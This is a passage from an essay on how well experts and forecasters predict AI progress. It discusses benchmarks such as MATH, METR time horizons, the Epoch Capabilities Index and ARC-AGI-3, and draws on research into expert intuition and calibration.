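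*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. That seems right, though the clearest evidence for real jumps comes from small models and narrow skills such as copying a sequence. Nobody has shown that a broad ability, such as doing research, would appear as suddenly. It may depend on hundreds of narrow skills that arrive at different times, in which case it could improve smoothly.

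### What produced the leap on MATH

Minerva's record score of 50.3% on MATH is a good case to examine because Lewkowycz and colleagues reported results for three model sizes at three stages. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
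| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Mathematical training made the largest difference, accounting for about 25 of the 41.5 points between the largest PaLM and the record. Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 38.5 billion fragments of mathematical text and took care to keep the formulas intact when they cleaned the web pages. After this training, the smallest model beat a version of PaLM more than 60 times its size.

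Voting among many answers to the same problem added the other 17 points. It works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct solutions reach the same answer. The 62-billion-parameter model produced the right final answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems. Some were lucky guesses, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that it would still have solved more than 68% without them, so the model could often solve problems that it got wrong on a single attempt.

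Size also mattered, but how much depended on what else the developers did. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7 points for plain PaLM, 20 points with mathematical training, and 25 points with both mathematical training and voting. The table may understate the value of size, because the extra training used only 26 billion fragments for the largest model and 164 billion for the smallest. Hendrycks and colleagues had found in 2021 that size barely helped on MATH, which was roughly true of the models they tested.

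The contribution of step-by-step reasoning is harder to isolate, because Minerva wrote out its solutions at every size and the main results include no comparison with direct answers. Wei and colleagues report that on school mathematics problems, writing out the steps helped only models trained with about 10^23 arithmetic operations or more, which had roughly 70 to 100 billion parameters. The models in the 2021 experiments were far smaller, which may explain why writing out the steps reduced their accuracy. Mathematical training would also have had less to improve without written reasoning, so the gains can't be divided into separate shares for the two.

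The improvement doesn't seem to have come from memorised answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved, and the model did not clearly do worse. They also read a sample of its correct answers and found faulty reasoning behind about 8% of them. A similar rate in the largest model would lower its score from 50.3% to about 46%, which would still be a very large improvement.

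But 6.9%, the best published score, was a misleading starting point. Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already publicly available, and it scored 19.1%. Part of the leap had therefore happened before Minerva appeared, but nobody had measured it on this test.

### Two broader measures

A single benchmark makes progress look jerky even when it isn't. Researchers have therefore built measures that combine many tasks.

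To estimate time horizons for METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The trend has been fairly regular for long periods, but its pace has changed by a factor of about two, enough to greatly alter a forecast several years ahead.

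Progress may also seem to jump because the scale used to measure it is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take 30, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system that improved at a constant rate would seem to jump from 3 minutes to 30 and then slow down.

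Some of the acceleration in a trend line that combines results from METR's original and revised tasks also comes from the change in tasks. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both sets and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, with considerable uncertainty.

The measured horizon also depends on the success rate required. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) put the horizon at 80% success at roughly a quarter of the horizon at 50%. The drop is much larger for work that has to be more reliable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a model in which a system has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under that model, a ten-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to about nine minutes at 99%. METR has too few long tasks to measure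 horizons above 16 hours reliably, and the best systems it has tested reached that range in spring 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores on many benchmarks, in coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work with tools. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time. This is item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form,

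expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the model's ability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

The formula shows how steady progress can produce a leap on each test. When a model's ability is three units below a benchmark's difficulty, it scores about 5%. If ability rises by one unit a year, the score rises to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% over the next six years. The model improves by the same amount every year, but the middle years look like a breakthrough and the later ones like a slowdown.

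On this index, ability has risen in nearly a straight line, even though the method uses no information about dates. The line has one clear bend. Epoch AI estimates, from data up to December 2025, that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives about 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The index therefore stayed on trend while scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose from about 5% to 97.6%.

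The index is weak at the top because, when a system solves nearly everything on most tests, only the few tests it still fails can determine its position. It also hides individual abilities, so a model could suddenly acquire one dangerous skill without any change in the index.

### One model, two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By July the record was about 30%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same day in September.

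The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, stores what has happened so far and carries out the model's moves. The lower score came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has available during a long game.

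Changing the harness therefore added 37 points, more than the record had gained between July and September on the like-for-like measure. It would be accurate to say that AI went from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months, but more than a third of that rise came from the change of harness. The earlier systems might also have scored higher with software built for them. The 62.7% figure is better for judging how quickly models are improving, while 99.9% is better for judging whether AI can now solve these games, since customers can use good software too.

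### Which jumps a forecaster could have seen

A steep rise in a metric is the easiest kind of jump to foresee, provided somebody has measured accuracy on the individual steps. Suppose accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95% by five points a year. The share of ten-step problems solved then goes from 11% to 20%, 35% and 60%. A forecaster who extended the first two scores in a straight line would predict 38% for the last year and miss by 22 points. One who knew the accuracy per step could get it right. The published scores on MATH counted only final answers, so forecasters could not get the accuracy per step from them.

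New methods are harder to forecast, because the forecaster must guess what other people will invent or combine. In August 2021 nobody could have listed the parts of Minerva, since PaLM and the voting method both date from 2022. By June 2022, other researchers had already used voting to raise PaLM's score on GSM8k, a school mathematics test, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Anyone with access to davinci-002 could also have found that this public model already scored well above the 12.7% that Hypermind's forecasters expected. A well-informed person could then have predicted a large rise, though probably not one to 50%. With a new harness, forecasters can at least ask which setup will count before they give a number.

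Even someone who fully understands a real jump in ability may be unable to predict when it will happen. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a forecaster can at most state the probability that a model of a given size will acquire the skill. Estimating that probability means training many copies of the model, which they note is too expensive with large models. An expert surprised by such a jump may therefore have made no mistake.

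Surges of public attention are different because the ability is already available to anyone who tries the system. Ganguli and colleagues warn that even a model's developers may not know what it can do until someone gives it the right input. Earlier access to GPT-3 might have made researchers less surprised in July 2020, but it would not have helped them predict ChatGPT's popularity.

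## Why trained judgement misreads the next system

Experienced researchers were surprised when Minerva set its record on MATH, even though anyone with access to OpenAI's public models could have measured part of the progress behind it beforehand. Experience makes quick judgement reliable only under certain conditions, which Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to identify in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often intuitions are wrong.

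Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that signs people can notice reliably predict what happens next. People also need enough practice to learn those signs, with quick, clear feedback on whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein take their definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, who had predicted a computer chess champion by 1967. Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer.

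### Firefighters, chess players and researchers

Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one option when deciding what to do. The commanders drew on more than ten years of experience to recognise the kind of fire. They imagined carrying out the first plan that came to mind, and looked for another only if they couldn't make it work. A building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs, and a commander soon learns whether he read them correctly. Chess is even more regular, because the rules never change. Chess masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and need about 10,000 hours to acquire their skill.

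A machine learning researcher who trains small networks every day may meet both conditions for that work, because she sees hundreds of runs and can tell within hours whether one is going wrong. She gets far less feedback when she guesses what next year's best system will do. If she makes one such guess every three months and waits a year for each answer, after ten years she will have learned the results of 36 guesses, about as many as the moves a chess player makes in one game. The early guesses were also about systems built by different methods, so their lessons may no longer apply.

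Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise", and think it is the norm in most professions. An auditor may be skilled at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. As a young man Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his certainty didn't fade. A researcher whose hunches about her own experiments are usually right can feel just as certain about next year's frontier system.

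AI progress does have regularities, such as the power laws for loss and the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Simple formulas often use weak regularities better than people do, because formulas are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat professionals in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. But Kahneman and Klein add that a formula is only suitable if conditions are unlikely to change. The 2021 trend line for MATH failed because it depended on methods staying the same.

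### Political experts

In the largest test of expert forecasting in a field with slow and ambiguous feedback, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

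The average combined two groups of experts. Those Tetlock called foxes drew on many sources, often said "however", and did slightly better than random guessing, whereas the hedgehogs, who applied one favourite idea to everything and were more confident, did worse than guessing. Gardner and Tetlock contrast both groups with weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions, quickly find out whether they were right, and are among the best calibrated professionals studied.

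Tetlock's result doesn't clearly imply that AI researchers should think like foxes. The people who expected the most from language models in 2020 relied on one big idea, that scale would keep improving the models, and they did well. Hedgehogs do worse on average, but one with the right idea can forecast better than every fox for years. However, nobody knew in advance which AI hedgehogs had the right idea.

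Tetlock doesn't go as far as Kahneman and Klein, who concluded from his work that long-term political forecasting is impossible. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and the forecasters had been rushed. Still, the result suggests that we should ask which questions a group of experts can answer, rather than whether they are good forecasters in general.

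### Tests of researchers on their own field

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested researchers on something close to their daily work. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which idea had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks, without showing the results. The 25 participants were researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and five were assigned to each of five topics. Most had published on their topic. Participants spent about nine minutes on each pair.

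A majority vote of the five picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. With so few pairs, the true rate could be roughly 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also scored the best researcher on each topic, and this group got 60.0%. But they chose the best performers using the same answers, which inflates the score. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best would average about 69%.

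The researchers agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. So the experts hardly shared a view of which ideas were promising, though they did tend to favour mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work.

A language model did better after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picked the better idea in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and in 77% of the full set of 1,585. The gap suggests that the researchers had received unusually hard pairs and might have done better on the rest. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues call that no better than guessing, but they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. Answering at random each time would have scored only 25% under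 that rule, so GPT-4.1 may have had some ability to pick the better idea even without fine-tuning.

Choosing between two ideas differs from predicting next year's frontier system, but it does bear on the Moorean reply. A researcher who dismisses a bold forecast is in effect claiming that none of the methods people will try in the next few years will work well enough. She has little basis for that claim if she can't tell which of two methods in her own speciality works better.

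Tests in other fields help to separate Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. People who run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page on live visitors, get plenty of clear feedback. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that fifteen of them, each with at least two years' experience, predicted the results of 50 past tests correctly 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they felt confident. They probably can't learn from practice because the look of a page is too weak a guide to how visitors will behave. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that experts predicted experimental results with only about 20% accuracy, but they were well calibrated, so they had a fair idea of when they were likely to be wrong.

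Researchers look much better when they can run experiments and react to the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 experts and 20 language models open-ended machine learning problems. Each expert or model decided what to try, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. Total computation was limited to 40 hours on one chip, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard. The experts matched the final result of OpenAI's o1 with only about 7% of the computation it used. But Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

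Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely measured this variation. So researchers are skilled at learning from experiments, as we would expect given how much they practise, but this skill is little help in predicting a system that nobody has built.

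People did better than language models in a test of wider judgement, though partly because of how the test works. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research. Their proposals matched the ideas published in the same fields in 2026 only 18% as well as human researchers' work did. This measures how well a model predicts what researchers will choose to do, and their choices may not be the best ones. Expert reviewers also expected the AI proposals to be less successful, but experts got this kind of prediction wrong in Wen and colleagues' test.

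### Caution that looks like pessimism

Some underestimates need no psychological explanation. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models how much each of 269 changes to a machine learning program would raise or lower its score. The best model, Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). All five underestimated the large effects. When a change had an effect of 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61.

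Bansal and colleagues treat the low slope as a fault, but any uncertain forecaster should have one. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the average outcome given what she knows. Then

slope of predictions against outcomes = R²

An ideal forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49, which is lower than Opus 5.5's. The other four models' slopes were also higher than their R² values, so by this standard all five models' predictions were slightly too bold.

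The study had no human participants, but the arithmetic applies to people too. A researcher who can foresee half of the variation in progress will underestimate the largest advances by about half and overestimate the largest disappointments by as much. These errors don't give her a reason to change how she forecasts. The arithmetic can't explain why a group's forecasts are too low on average across a fair sample of questions, so cases like the forecasts for MATH still need the explanations that follow.

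### Growth that compounds

Any explanation of experts' errors also has to account for forecasts that overestimated progress, such as Hinton's about radiologists. Linear thinking and the habit of treating current failures as limits can only make forecasts too low. But misjudging inputs, assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines, and giving careless opinions can cause errors in either direction.

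Linear thinking means expecting a quantity to keep rising by the same amount when it is multiplying. Suppose the best time horizon has gone from one hour to two in four months. A forecaster could expect it to grow by another hour every four months, or to double again in the same time.

| Months from now | One more hour each time | Another doubling each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
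| 4 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| 24 | 8 hours | 128 hours |

After four months the two forecasts differ by only an hour, which a forecaster could attribute to measurement error. After a year one is more than three times the other. Someone who assumes linear progress can therefore be nearly right at every short-term check and never notice the mistake.

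The record on AI contains little sign that forecasters thought linearly. The 2021 forecasts for MATH rose by 8 points in the second year, 10 in the third and 21 in the fourth. Many people in the AI Digest survey thought in multiples, predicting that the companies' revenue would double or triple, and they were still far too low. People do have trouble with a related calculation, in that they underestimate how fast a repeated risk adds up, a finding Tetlock and colleagues describe as well replicated. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes a 63% chance over a century if the years are independent.

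The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach eight hours by the end of 2030. If it kept gaining as many hours a month as the median expert expected for the rest of 2026, it would reach about 14 hours by then. Teaching the experts about exponential growth would not fix this, because the median forecast was below even linear growth.

### Money and computation

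A forecaster can understand exactly how models improve and still misjudge how much companies will spend on them. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both the superforecasters and the experts predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and predicted a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

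Companies rarely publish what a run costs, so any check is rough. Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip at $2.50. At that price, $180 million pays for 100,000 chips for 30 days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training a leading model already takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A run on 200,000 chips for twelve weeks would cost about $1 billion. Companies that own their chips may pay less, and smaller runs would still fall within the forecast, but the largest runs have very probably passed the 2030 figure several years early.

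The experts' first forecasts were much higher, according to readers of Planned Obsolescence who looked them up in the tournament's report. After discussion with the superforecasters, the experts lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The change made the experts' forecasts less accurate, and one reader suspected groupthink.

It is hard to say how much this error contributed to others, because nobody can predict a model's new abilities from its training budget. Forecasters sometimes overestimate inputs too, as the Metaculus crowd that Open Philanthropy studied did with growth in computing power. Overestimating spending could likewise make forecasts of AI progress too high.

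### What is hard for people

People know how hard a task is for a person but seldom how hard it is for a machine. Kahneman and Klein describe how people answer a hard question by answering an easier one instead, without noticing. When people are told that a student named Julie could read fluently at four, most guess a university grade as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Someone who wonders when AI will solve olympiad problems may similarly be judging by how few people can solve them.

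This explanation predicts that forecasters will underestimate AI progress on tasks that people find hard, such as competition mathematics, and overestimate it on tasks that most adults can do, such as driving. The MATH forecasts and the car executives' promises fit this pattern, as do some answers to AI Impacts' first survey of researchers, in 2016. Planned Obsolescence reports that progress was faster than those researchers expected in language and programming, and slower in robotics.

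Progress in games also came more slowly than the researchers expected, which doesn't fit the idea that human difficulty misleads forecasters. Beating the best players of a difficult game is hard for nearly everyone, so by this reasoning AI should have done it earlier than forecast. Writing an essay for a school history class doesn't fit well either. Many teenagers can do it, yet researchers in the summer of 2022 expected AI to need years, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. Human difficulty probably misleads forecasters about some tasks, but a proper test would have people rate the difficulty of many tasks and then check whether the ratings predict the forecasting errors.

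The closest thing to such a test is Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of software tasks. They found that the time people needed for a task was a good guide to its difficulty for AI only above about thirty minutes. A forecaster with experience of only short or only long tasks would learn the wrong rule for the other kind.

### Failures taken for limits

A system may fail because of a limit on what such systems can learn, or only because it had poor instructions or lacked suitable training data. An observer sees the same wrong answer in each case. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" predicted that progress would require new algorithms, but much of Minerva's improvement came from training on more mathematical text.

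Kahneman and Klein's account of anchoring suggests one way that present failures hold forecasts down. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 estimate the average at about $35,000 more than people who are first asked about $30,000. The number brings particular cars to mind, and the people it influences confidently deny that it had any effect. A participant in Hypermind's contest recalled that the site displayed the current score beside each question, and suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters towards that score. The best MATH score was 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7% may have felt bold.

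The mistakenly low starting figure for revenue in the AI Digest survey may have lowered the forecasts, and an equally mistaken high figure would presumably have raised them. The survey can't confirm this, because every forecaster saw the same page.

Treating failures as limits makes forecasts too low, but people also overestimate progress by generalising from successes. Simon and Hinton both took success on a few tasks as a sign that systems would soon succeed at very different ones.

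### Effort and incentives

Many of the most quoted opinions about AI are remarks that nobody was paid to get right. Quick answers can be wrong even when they are easy to check, as a well-known puzzle shows. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard say that the ball costs 10 cents, although a moment's checking shows that it costs 5. Kahneman and Klein note that people often skip such checks because checking takes effort.

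Steinhardt gave a similar explanation for why researchers' formal forecasts looked better than their offhand remarks. Haste can also make people expect too much, as Hinton apparently did when he overlooked the demand for scans.

But effort helps most when people can check their answer, as they can in the bat-and-ball problem. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study spent nine minutes on each pair of ideas and did no better than chance. The tournament's experts had months, prizes for accuracy and opponents who questioned their reasons, and they still moved their training-cost forecast in the wrong direction.

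## Whether intuition formed on past systems holds for frontier systems

The clearest failures of expert intuition about language models date from 2020 to 2022. A researcher who calls a forecast absurd today is judging different systems, and she has had years to learn from those failures. Whether they still count against her depends on this argument:

1. Researchers formed their intuitions about AI by working with past systems.
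2. Those intuitions failed when the systems changed.
3. Frontier systems differ from past ones in the ways that caused the failures.
4. So those intuitions are weak evidence about what frontier systems will be able to do.

Even if all three premises are true, they make the conclusion only probable. A researcher may have good intuition about new systems for reasons unrelated to old ones, though anyone who claims this should be able to point to a track record.

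### Intuitions learned from weaker systems

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) describes going back to talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021 and concluding that he had been plainly wrong about language models. He had thought of them as fun toys that might help with narrow tasks such as translation, and he held that view through the releases of GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM. When PaLM could explain jokes, he thought it was cute and waited for it to do something useful. By 2025 he found such models extremely useful in his own work. Because he could check his old talks, hindsight bias is less of a worry than in most such accounts.

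Premise 1 alone is not a criticism, because good intuitions also come from the past. A structural engineer has learned only from existing bridges, and we trust her judgment of the next one because it will resemble them. AI researchers have to judge systems that differ more from the ones they learned from. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a researcher who formed her intuitions about AI agents when they could complete one-hour tasks will, two years later, be judging agents that can complete a week and a half of skilled work.

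Researchers who joined the field after ChatGPT learned from better systems, so they may not share the old pessimism. But they have seen only fast progress, so their intuitions could prove too optimistic if it slows.

### Wrong about dates, or about what is possible?

Most of the recorded failures concern dates and scores. Coulom thought a Go program would need ten more years to beat a professional, but he never doubted that one eventually would. If all the mistakes were like his, a researcher who says that language models will never do original research could reply that nobody has caught experts wrongly ruling something out.

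Carlini made that sort of error. In about 2021, he thought it obvious that a program trained to predict the next fragment of text could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. That belief about what is possible was false. He was also fairly certain that such a program would not build an internal model of the world. Marcus and others still dispute whether he was wrong about that.

Carlini compares beliefs about the limits of language models with the belief that nobody can reach the Moon by building taller towers or better balloons. Physics explains why towers and balloons fail, but he knows of no comparable law for language models, only lines that people expect the models not to cross. He asks anyone who believes in a limit to name in advance a specific achievement that would change their mind.

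His candidate limits include that models can't learn from very few examples and can't produce better work than anything in their training data. He considered both limits partly broken by March 2025. For example, models trained on chess games between weak players had learned to play better than any of those players. A third candidate, that models can't create new knowledge, is harder to test, because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem.

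Experts have misjudged what is possible as well as when it would happen. But far fewer misjudgements about what is possible are on record, and people rarely state such claims precisely enough to check. Premise 2 is therefore much better supported for predictions of dates and scores than for claims that something can't be done at all.

### Errors in both directions

Hinton and the car executives expected too much, so we can't correct expert forecasts by always moving their dates earlier. Suppose half of a researcher's predictions come true in half the time she expected, and the other half take twice as long. If we halve all her estimates, the first group will be right, but the second will take four times as long as the new estimates.

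Her record would instead justify a wider range of dates. Suppose she thinks an ability will take about 20 years, with a 5% chance of it taking less than 10 and a 5% chance of it taking more than 40. If her past errors show that her ranges should be twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, both chances rise to about 21% while her central estimate stays at 20 years.

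This undermines the Moorean reply even though it doesn't make her expect AI sooner. The reply depends on giving a very low probability to an early date, and that probability has quadrupled. Enthusiasts lose some confidence too, since the chance of a very late date has risen as much.

Carlini reached a similar view. In 2025 he said he would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also said he would not be surprised if they only became cheaper and better in the usual way. He expected something in between. Such a wide forecast is hard to prove wrong, but it was more honest than the confident one he had given up.

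### Which experts?

The term "expert intuition" also covers people who disagreed. Sutskever expected scale to work when many of his colleagues didn't, and some researchers at AI companies now expect full automation of AI research within a few years. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If a third of a field finds a forecast absurd and another third finds it likely, nobody can reject it by appealing to the field's intuition.

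This is a fair objection to the argument as stated, since premise 2 is false of the researchers who were right. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on expert disbelief today, because they would have to show that the disbelievers are the ones with good judgement. Past success alone wouldn't show this, since someone who was right about scale in 2020 may have had one correct idea that has no bearing on robots or hospitals.

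Written forecasts are a better guide, and those from 2022 and 2025 were much more accurate than those from 2021. Critics of the argument can say that experts have already corrected themselves, but the improved forecasts were numerical, mostly looked about a year ahead, and were made just after experts had been shocked by how wrong they could be. A researcher who rejects a claim about the next decade because it sounds absurd has usually done none of the work that went into those forecasts. If she has a record of scored forecasts, though, her judgment deserves more weight than the argument's conclusion suggests, at least on similar questions.

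### More Is Different for AI

Steinhardt made the best-known case for premise 3 in a series of essays, *More Is Different for AI*. The main essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022), came out in January, almost six months before Minerva. The series takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that changes in quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. Similarly, if 10,000 cars can cross a stretch of highway in 15 minutes, 20,000 may need more than an hour.

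Steinhardt uses "emergence" to mean any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, whether sudden or gradual. This is broader than the definition that Wei and colleagues published later that year. The finding that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers doesn't refute him, because his argument doesn't require sudden changes.

In one of his examples, cheaper storage made a different approach to translation practical. Researchers had proposed learning translation from data in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model, which learned from 2.87 million sentences, until 1988. In 1981 a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 2021 dollars, and by 1990 it cost about $9,000. His other examples are the deep networks that faster hardware allowed, few-shot prompting in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and "grokking". In grokking, a small network learns its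 training examples perfectly after about 1,000 steps but fails on nearly all new ones. If training continues for hundreds of thousands of steps, it learns to solve those too.

He says most machine learning researchers predict the future by extending measured trends. But he dates his four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and extending that pattern suggests that trends will break more and more often, so extrapolation would fail more often too.

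The claim that breaks are becoming more frequent is weakly supported. Steinhardt chose the four examples himself, and he admits that selection and the vividness of recent events may have influenced the list. A historian writing in 1996 might likewise have remembered more changes from the previous five years than from the twenty before. Steinhardt's more modest claim, that systems would keep showing new behaviour that past trends didn't suggest, did well, as the leap on MATH came within six months.

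Believing that systems change abruptly did not make Steinhardt's own intuitions accurate, since someone can know this without knowing which score will change next. In October 2021, he criticised other researchers in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* for recognising emergence without drawing its full consequences. Two months earlier, the pace of progress his forecasters expected on MATH had seemed wild to him, but actual progress was even faster.

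Premise 3 also requires today's systems to be changing in the relevant way, and they are. Post-training and extra computation, which produced recent gains, are the same type of change as the new training data and voting behind Minerva. Researchers have now seen such changes and can allow for some of them, but not for a method they haven't thought of.

### What carries over

Steinhardt still sees some value in experience with current systems, arguing in the same series that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, deliberate alterations to a picture can fool a neural network. Networks have since changed a great deal, but as far as he knew in 2022, all of them still had this weakness. Forecasters in his 2021 contest expected slightly too much progress against it, so a researcher with a gut feeling that the problem would persist would have beaten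 them.

He offers biology as another precedent. A group of scientists studied viruses that attack bacteria, which many colleagues thought too simple to teach them much, and their discoveries helped found molecular biology. One reader replied that aliens who had studied only bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by dividing in two. The biologists already knew a lot about humans and could tell which findings to look for, whereas nobody has seen the AI systems of 2030.

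To allow for this, Steinhardt recommends comparing future systems with several things at once, and he considers three in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*. Current systems are the obvious starting point, but they lack whatever abilities have yet to emerge. Comparing AI with people suggests some of those abilities but risks treating a machine like a person. Imagining an ideal optimiser, which pursues a goal perfectly, can reveal problems that the other two comparisons would miss, but it ignores most of what researchers know about real networks.

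He then quantified his preferences in *Anchor Weights for ML*. He gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, and thought experiments 2. Nothing else gets more than 0.5. Current systems therefore receive a little over a third of the total, and he says he can't see how anyone could defend giving nearly all the weight to either current systems or thought experiments. A commenter objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems may resemble people in some ways and not in others.

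Steinhardt also has a rule for ideas that sound strange. If one of his three main approaches suggests a hypothesis and he can't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. This is more useful than dismissing the idea at once, but the 30% is itself an expert's intuition, since no record of scored predictions supports it.

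### When explicit models fail

Relying on a trend or a model instead of intuition can also fail. Carlini warns of this with the example of NASA's share of the federal budget, which began at 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Another seven years at that pace would have taken it to 160% of the budget. Instead, it fell by half within five years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

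Ajeya Cotra built a detailed model to estimate when advanced AI would arrive, and its dates now look too late. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one participant defended her work by arguing that nearly every input was about right except the speed at which better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs. Cotra had taken that figure from the only study available, and it was far too low.

One bad input can make a model's forecast wrong by decades, even if its other estimates are careful, because the error compounds. If better methods halve the necessary computation every year, it falls 1,024-fold in ten years, but if they halve it every two years, it falls only 32-fold.

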